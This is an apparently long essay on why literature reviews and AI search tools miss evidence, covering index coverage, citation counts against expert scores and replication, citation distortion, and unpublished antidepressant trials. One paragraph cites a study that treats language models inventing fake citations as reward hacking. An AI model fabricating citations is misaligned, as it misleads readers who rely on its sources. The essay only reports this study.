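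The citation figure needs more caution. Devex's *World Bank data* notes that the citations came from Google Scholar and that people can read a report without downloading it. A report that shaped a ministry's policy through a printed copy would count as unread and uncited.

In 2025 the United Nations published similar figures about its own reports. Its secretariat had produced 1,100 in the previous year, 20% more than in 1990, and the most popular 5% each had over 5,500 downloads, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). One in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads, according to NDTV's *UN report reveals that United Nations reports are not widely read*. These numbers are much higher than the World Bank's, but the two organisations publish different kinds of report and may count downloads differently.

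Scholarly indexes hold some of this material. OpenAlex offers an optional extension of 192 million lower-quality records, drawn from institutional repositories and from DataCite, which registers datasets and other research outputs. A tool that searches only the standard version won't find any of them.

### Blog and forum posts

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, publish much of their work in online posts. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected what alignment research they could find. Their collection included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, compared with 707 papers on arXiv. The rest included wiki entries, talk transcripts, newsletter summaries, books and other manuscripts.

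Nobody appears to have published a count of how much of this the scholarly indexes hold, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. An index that held all the arXiv papers and nothing else would contain 12% of the roughly 6,060 items. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a text classifier, which identified another 4,621 arXiv papers as relevant. Including those would raise arXiv's share to about half. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field. Counting items is also a crude measure, since a two-page post counts as much as a long paper.

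The split by topic is more troubling than the total. Theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, on human values and on governance tended to appear on the forum, while applied work tended to appear on arXiv. A review built from arXiv would therefore be incomplete and also give a distorted picture of what the field thinks about.

Google Scholar has indexed some posts of this kind. In November 2022 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, noted in *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* that posts from that forum had begun to appear. Only about 48 were listed, some with the wrong title, and users could not work out why those posts were included and others were not. An AI tool with access to the open web can reach the forums directly, but one that searches only a scholarly index would be limited to selections like this one.

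### Records whose text nobody can open

Besides paywalls and dead links, a missing text layer can keep a tool from reading a document in its index. A scanned report is a set of pictures until somebody runs text recognition on it, and until then no word search can match its contents. Publishers' websites can also block automated visitors, which affects AI tools but not a person with a browser.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a scoping review of software that analyses student feedback, had no PDF for 527 of its 1,484 records. The reviewers tested whether the missing items were mostly old papers, theses or papers with titles in non-Latin scripts, and found no support for this. Compared with the papers they had obtained, the missing items were more often recent, the share behind a paywall was 54 percentage points higher, and the share without an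 abstract was about 30 points higher. But the reviewers had collected their records by following citations, so they had probably missed many peripheral documents before they tried to download any PDFs.

In the OpenAlex language check, Céspedes and colleagues' coders also could not find 986 of 6,836 articles, even after following OpenAlex's links and trying repositories and search engines.

Free copies can disappear too. *Evidence of Open Access of scientific publications in Google Scholar* (2018) notes that a copyright dispute forced ResearchGate, a social network for academics, to take down a significant number of articles, and that copies on personal websites are also unstable.

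*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an AI judge to look up citations that language models had written, but publishers' sites blocked some of its lookups, most often for medical citations. A citation the judge couldn't check might have been a real paper behind a paywall or an obscure title that didn't exist. The study treated these cases as missing data, and they affected few of its results. A review tool that discards every citation it can't verify would lose real papers along with invented ones.

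Human readers have long had a milder version of the same problem. In a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in the Japanese commentary *FUTONバイアス*, Reinhard Wentz proposed the name "FUTON bias" (from "full text on the net") for the tendency to favour papers that are easy to open online. He expected it to affect students and staff with little search experience, but not researchers used to comprehensive searches.

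Most later studies found that freely available papers get more citations. But journals and authors may make their better work free, so quality may explain some of the difference. The sociologist James Evans found that the effect was at least ten times larger when he compared different journals than when he controlled for the differences between them, according to The Scientist's *Online access = more citations*. He also found that researchers cited fewer and more recent articles as journals went online, Pool and Harris report in *Online access changes citation patterns*.

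A 2008 trial avoided the quality problem by randomly choosing which articles to make free. The free articles were downloaded more, but were not cited significantly more within a year. Harnad (2008), in *On Eggs and Citations*, objected that a year was too short. His best evidence is that articles made free without randomisation showed no citation advantage in that year either, although other studies had repeatedly found one for such articles. If the trial couldn't detect the usual advantage, its failure to find one for the randomised articles is weak evidence that they had none. Free text clearly brings more downloads, but its effect on citations is uncertain and probably much smaller than the raw comparisons suggest.

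The effect could well be stronger for AI tools. A researcher who wants a paywalled paper can use a library or write to the author, but a tool without a library login has only the abstract, if there is one.

### Whether the missing items mattered

A coverage count can show that an index did not hold a document on a certain date, but it provides little evidence of what a reader lost. The documents that only Google Scholar found had far fewer citations than those in Scopus or Web of Science, which might mean that they were weaker or that fewer people could find them. However, the 219 documents missing from the subscription databases were among the most cited of their year.

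Bigger indexes also contain more records that aren't research. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief" and got 1,751 results, 74% of them classified as articles. Mongeon and colleagues found 303,582 records that OpenAlex classified as articles or reviews and Web of Science classified as something else, such as an editorial or a book review. They checked 645 by hand and found that OpenAlex had misclassified 93.5% of them. Counting every extra record in OpenAlex as a missed study would therefore exaggerate how much research Web of Science leaves out.

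A World Bank report with no downloads might contain the only evaluation of one country's school meals, or it might be useful only to the ministry that asked for it. The download count doesn't show which, so somebody has to read the report to find out.

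## Citation counts and prestige compared with other measures of quality

A search tool that finds thousands of papers needs a quick way to rank them by quality, usually citation counts, the rank of the journal or the standing of the author. If these measures are accurate, a review that cites only well-known papers misses little of value. Researchers have checked them against expert scores, replication attempts and errors in published statistics. Citation counts match expert opinion fairly well in some sciences and hardly at all in the humanities, and they seem to give almost no information about whether a result in psychology will replicate.

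### What a citation can mean

The basic case for counting citations is that researchers cite work they found useful. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) lists several objections. Authors also cite papers to fill in background, to refute them, or to show that a new method beats an old one, and they favour well-known scholars, friends and editors. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) summarises earlier research which found that citation counts also vary with the length of a paper's title.

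If a trial of school meals has 40 citations, 25 might come from introductions that cite it for the statement "many countries provide school meals", and five from critics of the trial's method. Web of Science now sorts some citations into background, basis, support, differ and discuss, as Maastricht University Library's *Citations and citation databases* explains, but a plain count adds them all together.

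Useful work can also go uncited. MacRoberts and MacRoberts studied whether scientists cite the publications that influenced them. According to *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality*, they found that scientists credited some publications every time they used them, used others but rarely or never cited them, and cited a third group mainly through secondary sources. The third pattern is bad for peripheral sources, because an author who takes a fact from a review often cites the review instead of the field report behind it. *There are many ways for research to be influential, not just citations* gives an example of the second pattern, a paper on the mental health of conservation biologists that prompted useful discussions at a laboratory's meeting in the United States, which a citation count would not record.

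Research quality is usually divided into soundness, originality and usefulness to science or society. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2019 overview by Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters for the view that citations best reflect usefulness to other scientists. But someone who wants to know whether school meals raise attendance mainly needs sound studies, and their originality hardly matters. *Citations* (2016) argues that early citations reflect activity at the research front, where many claims don't last, while later ones can show that a claim has become a standard point of reference.

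### Citations against expert scores

Nobody can observe research quality directly (*Science of science*, 2022), so any test of citations needs another imperfect measure for comparison. The largest source of expert scores is the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps decide how much public money universities get. In 2021, more than 1,000 experts scored 185,594 outputs from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Two experts first scored each output independently.

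Thelwall and colleagues compared these scores with citations for 87,739 journal articles from 2014 to 2018. Medical papers collect far more citations than history papers, so they adjusted each article's count c for its field and year:

adjusted count = ln(1 + c) ÷ (average of ln(1 + c) for that field and year)

The logarithm stops a handful of hugely cited papers from dominating the average. A value of 1 is the world average.

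Scores correlated positively with adjusted citation counts in all 34 fields, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It was highest in chemistry, at 0.57, and was 0.35 in mathematics. Physics, biology and medicine were also near the top, the arts and humanities were at the bottom, and the social sciences and engineering mostly fell in between. No field's 25 most-cited articles all got four stars, and in most fields even an extremely highly cited article was likely to get fewer than four.

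The true relationship could be stronger than this. Each expert had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year, and hurried scoring adds a lot of random error, which lowers any correlation. Peer review is noisy even when reviewers have fewer papers. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference in which two panels independently judged the same submissions. Their decisions scored 60% on a measure of arbitrariness, where pure chance would have scored 78%.

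But the scores and the citations share some influences, which raises the correlation. In 11 of the 34 fields, experts who disagreed could look at citation data, and all the experts read published articles with the journal and the authors' names attached. Academics had submitted what they considered their best work, so the study is weak evidence of how well citations separate competent research from bad research, which may be the easier task.

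Journal rank did no better. The usual measure is the impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a year to a journal's papers from the preceding two years, as defined by DORA, a campaign against judging research by journal metrics. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (2022) compared a similar journal average with the same REF scores. The correlation did not exceed 0.5 in any REF field, according to Times Higher Education's *High REF scores linked to strong journal impact factors*. For the 2014 assessment of psychiatry, clinical psychology and neurology, *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) reports mostly weak to moderate correlations between 15 metrics and the panel's judgements. Of the 15, a measure of journal rank had the strongest correlation.

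### The same manuscript under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) is an experimental counterpart to Merton's story of the committee that turned down Lord Rayleigh's unsigned paper. The experiment used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. Both also helped run the experiment. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and varied which author's name they saw.

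The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that didn't name an author. Each then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Author shown | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

A reviewer could reasonably give a Nobel laureate some benefit of the doubt, since his earlier work is evidence about how careful he is. But that can't explain why reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the figures and tables, which they could judge for themselves.

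The experiment used one manuscript and an extreme gap in prominence between the authors, and it can't show which verdict was right. The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. Other reviewers, who learned from the invitation that Inoua was the author and still agreed to review, were milder, and their verdicts were not significantly harsher than those of reviewers who saw no name. Smith's advantage remained large in the same comparison.

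A similar effect seems to occur outside experiments. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation.

If changing an author's name can raise the rejection rate from 23% to 65%, some of the agreement between prestige and expert opinion probably exists because prestige influences the experts. Replications and checks of published statistics depend much less on authors' reputations.

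### Replication

To replicate a study, researchers run it again with new data and see whether the result holds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 papers in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% mentioned the failure.

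Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, reported 153 more citations for nonreplicable papers, which the press release turned into "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman corrected this in a 2024 blog post with the same title, and agreed with a more serious objection from Carol Ting. The study called a paper nonreplicable if a single repeat missed a threshold of statistical significance, but a repeat can miss it by chance even when the original finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used a measure without a cut-off, the size of the repeated effect relative to the original. Papers with weaker repeats again had more citations, but this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

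A reader commenting on the post suggested that the projects might have produced the pattern by choosing papers for being famous or surprising. This objection is weaker, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy picked those three projects for their objective selection rules.

Other analyses found no link in either direction. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised*, looked at 99 psychology studies. Those that replicated had about 8% fewer citations, with a margin of error from about a third fewer to 29% more. Dougherty and Horne used 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and their data favoured no link between citations and replication by 13 to 1. However, all three analyses include studies from the same large psychology project, so these results are not independent confirmations. The claim that unreliable papers attract more citations is weakly supported. It is much safer to say that,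 in psychology, a high citation count is no reason to expect a finding to replicate.

A much larger project has since shown how uncertain replication is as a measure of quality. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The abstract reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

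*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often don't contain enough information to settle whether a replication succeeded. This supports Ting's objection. The null results also deserve some caution, because a noisy measure of replicability can hide a real but modest link with citations.

### Statistical errors and journal rank

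Dougherty and Horne also ran a test that needs no replications, using data from a program that recalculates published significance tests from the other numbers in each paper. In 45,144 articles from psychology and neuroscience, about one in eight had at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant, and most of these errors made a result look significant when it wasn't.

Citation counts had no relationship with the rate of such errors once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, the journal and the year. Articles with an error averaged 52 citations, against 47 for those without, but that comparison is misleading because a paper with more tests has more chances to contain an error. Journal rank was a slightly better guide to the error rate. Errors fell from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest, but nearly all of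 the improvement came among journals with impact factors below 2.

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, gathered similar checks from other fields.

| Field | What researchers checked | Higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|
| Crystallography | Quality of molecular models | Five leading journals were below average |
| Psychiatric genetics | Size of reported effects in 81 studies | More exaggerated, with smaller samples |
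| Neuroscience | Statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) | No relationship in one study, lower power in another |
| Animal experiments | Reporting of random assignment and blinding in 2,671 papers | Less random assignment, no difference in blinding |
| Medicine | Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two studies, no relationship in two |
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Fewer duplicates |

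Brembs concludes that, on the most cautious reading, reliability doesn't depend on a journal's rank. That seems fair, although he is a strong critic of the journal system and surveyed the evidence quickly. At least one finding he cites conflicts with later work. In a study of 18 journals, higher-ranked ones had more errors in their significance tests, but Dougherty and Horne found the opposite in a much larger set. Both differences were small.

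Prestige does not guarantee soundness. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* examined 18 psychology articles and judged the results of 15 to be too good to be true, given how often experiments of that size should fail by chance. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that re-ran the analyses in recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced the results in 58% of cases when they started from the authors' final dataset, but in 28% when they started from the raw data. Neither study compared these journals with obscure ones, which might have done worse.

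Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that tougher selection doesn't produce sounder papers because reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, but they admit that their data can't test this. The explanation may be simpler. Surprising results are more likely than others to be flukes, and they also attract attention, so a review process that held every paper to the same standard could still leave the best-known findings no more reliable than the rest.

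### What a correlation of 0.4 misses

Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and citations correlate at 0.4 with true quality, which is near the upper end of the range Thelwall and colleagues found. Suppose also that quality and the logarithm of citations have a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both follow bell curves and the relationship between them is a straight line with random scatter. The top tenth on either measure is then the 100 papers more than about 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

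In a field of 1,000 papers, the chance that a paper is in both the best tenth and the most-cited tenth is about 2.7%, so the two groups share about 27 papers. The other 73 or so of the best 100 are outside the most-cited tenth, and about 23 of those are in the less-cited half of the field.

The same calculation at other correlations gives:

| Correlation | Best 100 papers inside the most-cited tenth | Best 100 papers outside it |
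|---|---|---|
| 0 (no relationship) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 87 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 73 |
| 0.57 (chemistry) | 37 | 63 |

Citation counts don't follow the bell curve exactly, especially where many papers have none, so these figures are approximate. The correlation with true quality is also unknown, because the REF scores are only the opinions of busy experts. But the most-cited tenth would contain most of the best papers only if the correlation were far stronger than any in the REF data.

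### When a citation filter is good enough

The best argument for using citations is that they improve greatly on random choice for almost no effort. In the table, at a correlation of 0.4, the 100 most-cited papers include 27 of the best 100, while a random choice would include ten. In the fields with the highest correlations, Thelwall and colleagues think it would be possible but surprising to find an excellent article with few citations.

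Citation counts match expert scores even better when both are averaged over many papers. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier studies that ranked whole university departments by average citations and by average expert score, and found correlations of 0.9 in psychology and 0.8 in library and information science. Averaging cancels much of the luck in individual counts. This is a good reason to use citations when comparing large departments, but a literature review has to choose individual papers, where the luck remains. Averaging also can't remove a bias that affects a whole group, for example if qualitative studies get fewer citations than equally good quantitative ones.

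Citation counts are an especially weak filter for new papers. Thelwall and colleagues gave every article at least two years to collect citations and found that waiting longer changed the correlations little, but a paper published last month has not had that time. Being original seems to be less of a disadvantage than being recent. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that more novel papers received slightly more citations in their first year.

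Citation counts are often wrong for local research and work in languages other than English. Imperial College London's *Citation metrics* warns that they may omit citations from articles that aren't in English. A Chinese study of school meals could be the standard work among Chinese researchers and still have hardly any citations in OpenAlex, which holds few reference lists from China's core journals.

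Citation counts are also a poor measure of applied work and agency reports, since the intended readers are often officials who don't write papers. Citation databases leave out many reports and books. The REF study covered only journal articles by UK academics, so its correlations don't apply to a ministry's evaluation or a thesis. For sources like these, a count of zero is closer to missing data than to a low score, but a tool that ranks by citations will still put them at the bottom.

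A paper isn't good just because it is obscure. In the 1,000-paper example, the less-cited half contains 23 of the best 100 papers, so fewer than one in 20 of its 500 papers are among the best, compared with one in 10 across the whole field. Those 23 are still worth finding, but a reader can't use citation counts to tell them from the other 477, so a person or a tool has to judge the papers by their content.

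## What changes when overlooked evidence is put back

Several teams have recovered evidence that most reviews overlooked and checked whether it changed the conclusion. In one case, an antidepressant had looked clearly better than a placebo, but with that evidence included it was no better by any reliable measure. In ordinary medical reviews, though, adding obscure sources has usually changed the average result very little.

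### Citations for a claim about muscle disease

Many papers on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, state that beta amyloid builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every statement of this claim in the English-language papers indexed by PubMed, a large medical database, and traced which papers each statement cited.

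The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. Greenberg compared ten papers that had looked for the protein or its precursors in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. The other six weakened or contradicted it.

The quality of the four papers didn't explain this. All four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave a count of affected muscle fibres. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

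Greenberg calls this citation bias, and it seemed to depend on what a paper found rather than who wrote it. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. One of the two reported that immune cells produced the protein in several inflammatory muscle diseases, which would undermine the protein's special link to this disease. Its authors never cited it again, although they cited other experimental papers on the protein 104 times.

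Greenberg also describes "amplification", the growth of support through papers that have no data on the claim. If a new paper cites a review that cites an experiment, a chain of citations links the new paper to the experiment. Ten more papers citing the review add ten more chains without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 for the critical view. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because chains multiply so easily, but the citation counts were also lopsided, at 636 supportive and 21 critical. Of all the chains, 95% passed through four reviews by one research group.

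Greenberg also found what he calls invention. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that they come first. Nine of the 37 citations for this point about timing led to papers that didn't discuss timing. Another paper had found the protein in a few fibres from two patients and in none from three others, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

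To test the effect of the bias, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper making the claim also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. He ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten most authoritative papers in the real network all supported the claim, but in the simulated network five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

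This is strong evidence that the literature made the claim look more settled than it was. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since Greenberg ran no laboratory experiments. He also studied only one claim. Sorting statements into supportive and critical takes judgement, although a second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The distortion also reached funding decisions. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained biased citations or invention.

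The six critical papers were all in PubMed, where Greenberg's keyword search found them. But the reviews left out the critical findings, and at least one review cited the study of five patients as confirmation. A tool that followed the reviews' references would probably have missed most of the six papers, and it would have found the five-patient study cited as support. It would also have found about 200 papers repeating the claim, few of which had their own data on it.

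### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify in advance how they will analyse them. They must later submit the results, good or bad. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then looked for matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and three were published as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared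 positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

Finding the missing trials would not have fully corrected this. A reviewer who found all 23 but trusted the published articles would still have counted 49 of the 74 trials as positive, or 66%. In the 11 misleading articles, the authors had played down or omitted the result they had told the FDA would be the main one, and highlighted a more favorable one.

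The size of the drugs' benefit changed less than the share of successful trials. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs looked weaker in the complete record, but each still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

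The inflation also varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, but its effect still fell by 10% when the FDA's figures replaced the journals', and the effect of nefazodone fell by 41%. Reviewers often look for missing studies by plotting each trial's result against its size, because small trials with poor results are the most likely to go unpublished. Those plots did not reveal the problem for any of the 12 drugs.

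Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. This time, journals had reported 47% of the negative trials faithfully, up from about a tenth. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, half the earlier gap. Nearly all of the difference came from two drugs, including vilazodone, which had five unpublished negative trials described in one review as "astonishingly unfavorable". There was no such bias for the two newest drugs.

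The gap disappeared in a second analysis that used only clearly approved doses. But the FDA approves the doses that worked, so this analysis leaves out many of the failures, which makes its result less reassuring. The improvement is probably real, and the trial registration laws and journal rules introduced from 2005 probably helped, though comparing old and new drugs can't prove it.

### Reboxetine

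Reboxetine is an antidepressant that many European countries have approved since 1997 but the United States rejected. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) reports an assessment of the drug by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. A search of five databases found 2,596 records but only ten eligible trials. Searches of trial registries and the websites of the European and American regulators found no others.

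But earlier reviews mentioned further trials, so the institute asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a complete list, which Pfizer didn't supply. The institute published a preliminary report concluding that it couldn't assess the drug because it lacked data on almost two thirds of about 4,600 patients. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

The final comparison covered 13 trials and 4,098 patients, and data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Only one of the seven trials that compared remission on reboxetine and placebo had been properly published. In that trial, 48% of patients on reboxetine went into remission, against 27% on placebo. Across all seven trials, the figures were 43% and 39%.

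In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common on reboxetine, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. SSRIs are a group of antidepressants that includes fluoxetine.

| Comparison | Published evidence | All evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| 12 older antidepressants, share of trials positive | 94% | 51% |
| 12 older antidepressants, average effect | 0.41 | 0.31 |
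| Four newer antidepressants, average effect | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reboxetine against placebo, odds ratio for remission | 2.51 (1.49–4.25) | 1.17 (0.91–1.51) |
| Reboxetine against SSRIs, odds ratio for remission | 0.98 (0.68–1.40) | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Reboxetine against placebo, odds ratio for stopping because of side effects | 0.95 (0.45–1.99) | 2.21 (1.45–3.37) |

Eyding and colleagues concluded that reboxetine is, overall, ineffective and potentially harmful. Hospital patients may be an exception. In one trial, which Eyding's team left out because it lasted only four weeks, 60% of inpatients responded to reboxetine and 35% to placebo.

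The missing trials had misled other reviewers. A British clinical guideline relied on the published studies and called reboxetine better than a placebo and as effective as other antidepressants. A large review by Cipriani and colleagues did not use the unpublished trials either, but it ranked reboxetine last of 12 antidepressants, so an incomplete review can still reach roughly the right answer. Papakostas and colleagues had the same unpublished comparisons with SSRIs as Eyding's team but found no significant difference in response, for reasons that Eyding's team could not explain.

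No search tool could have found these trials, because they were in a company's archive. But a careful reader of the earlier reviews could have noticed that the trials existed, which would have been a good reason to distrust the published average.

### Grey literature in ordinary reviews

Antidepressants could be an unusually bad case, so researchers have compared published with grey or unpublished studies across many meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. A Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues examined five such comparisons. All five found larger treatment effects in published trials than in grey ones, according to *Searching for studies*, a guide for writing Campbell systematic reviews.

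Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, gathered seven comparisons with 187 meta-analyses and found a weaker pattern. (Their discussion section also gives Hopewell's result backwards, as a larger effect in grey trials. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* agrees with the Campbell guide on the direction.)

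| Subject | Meta-analyses | Effect of grey or unpublished studies |
|---|---|---|
| Several medical specialties, to 1995 | 41 | Published trials were 15% more favourable; removing grey trials altered statistical significance in three cases |
| Several medical specialties, to 1998 | 60 | Published trials were 7% more favourable, which could be chance; removing grey trials changed 72% of the results by less than 5% |
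| Benefits of drugs approved in 2001 and 2002 | 41 | Adding FDA data lowered the effect in 46% and raised it in 46% |
| Cancer | 11 | The average reduction in risk fell from 7% to 4% |
| Surgery | 10 | Little change |
| Newer and older drugs for schizophrenia | 3 | Almost the same estimates, with narrower intervals |
| Side effects of drugs | 20 | Narrower intervals in 15, with no consistent direction |

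Schmucker and colleagues conclude that leaving out this material exaggerates benefits in only a minority of reviews. Their conclusion fits the table as a whole but is a little generous in places. For example, they don't count the cancer result as a significant change, although it removes about 40% of the apparent benefit.

A more basic limit is that most of these comparisons can't measure the effect of studies that no reviewer found, because they started from finished reviews, took out the grey studies, and recalculated the results. If the original searches mostly turned up grey studies that agreed with the published ones, removing them would change little, and searching for grey literature would wrongly seem unimportant. Schmucker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that only one of the seven comparisons clearly allowed for other differences between published and unpublished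 studies, such as their aims or dosages.

Finished reviews can include very few grey studies. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examined 129 meta-analyses relevant to children's health. Nearly all the reviews had looked for unpublished studies, but only 15 of the 780 included studies were unpublished. Another 15 were dissertations, which only 28 of the reviews had searched for. Dissertations made up 7.6% of the studies in reviews of developmental problems, compared with 0.5% in reviews of respiratory infections, which searched for them far less often. A low count can therefore mean that a field has few dissertations or that reviewers didn't look for them.

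*Searching for studies* reports that conference abstracts and other grey sources make up about 10% of the studies cited in Cochrane reviews. These sources can still include the best study on a question. The same text describes a review of multisystemic therapy, a treatment programme for young people with serious behaviour problems, in which the largest and most rigorous experiment had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or a book.

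There are reasonable arguments for leaving grey literature out. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* notes that much of it has not been peer reviewed, that others may struggle to repeat the search, and that a study can be counted twice if it later becomes an article. Double counting is a practical risk. *Systematic reviews of epidemiology in diabetes* reports that a search for diabetes studies found 51 dissertations, 92% of which seemed to have become articles in the two main medical databases. Searching for those dissertations would have added work but little evidence. Schmucker and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of meta-analysis authors, but only 47% of journal editors, wanted to include unpublished studies.

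### Studies in other languages

Comparisons by language have produced similarly mixed results. *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* reassessed official German evaluations of medical treatments after removing non-English publications. It counted a conclusion as changed if its certainty rose or fell, or if no data remained. As the title suggests, losing these publications rarely mattered enough to justify searching for them.

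That test has the same limit as the tests of grey literature, since it could only remove studies that someone had already found. Many reviewers don't look very hard for studies in languages other than English. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* cites a survey of 300 Cochrane reviews in which 27% openly excluded such studies, 39% explicitly searched for them and 15% included any. Of the children's health reviews, 99% had searched for them but only 12% included any. Either few relevant studies existed or the searches were poor at finding them.

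The effect also varies by field. *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?* describes work by Moher and colleagues, who found that restricting the language made no difference to reviews of conventional treatments but substantially changed reviews of complementary and alternative medicine. Other researchers found that English-only meta-analyses gave more cautious estimates, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers sent their best results to English-language journals and their disappointing results to local ones.

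The evidence is too mixed to justify excluding studies in other languages on the assumption that they are worse. Some comparisons have found better designs or fuller reporting in English-language studies, and others have found no significant difference.

### Random loss and selective loss

Much of this disagreement comes down to two quantities, how much evidence is missing and how different it is:

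shift in the average = share missing × (average of what remains − average of what is missing)

The share should reflect the size of the studies as well as their number. For the older antidepressants, the unpublished trials included 27% of the patients. In the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, a difference of 0.22. The formula therefore gives a shift of 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, which matches the fall from 0.37 to 0.31 when Turner and colleagues included every trial. The average in the journal articles was higher still, at 0.41, because of how the journals reported the published trials.

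In a set of 60 meta-analyses from several specialties, trials from the grey literature included only 13% of the patients, and published trials had results that were 7% more favourable. Leaving out the grey literature would shift the average result by about 1%, but the changes in individual reviews ranged from a 28% decrease in benefit to a 24% increase.

Loss is random here when it is unrelated to what a study found. The bracket in the formula is then zero on average, and the main effect is greater uncertainty. When studies with certain results are more likely to be missed, the loss is selective and biases the answer.

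Suppose 20 trials of equal size measure a true effect of 0.30, and their results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15. A review of all 20 would typically report an interval of about 0.23 to 0.37. If the review misses ten trials at random, the interval widens to about 0.21 to 0.39. If it misses the ten with the weakest results, the average rises to about 0.42 and the interval becomes 0.33 to 0.51, which excludes the true effect.

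A larger literature reduces the error from missing studies only if they are missing at random. With 200 trials and the weaker half missing, the interval would narrow to about 0.39 to 0.45, so the review's estimate would look more precise but be just as wrong.

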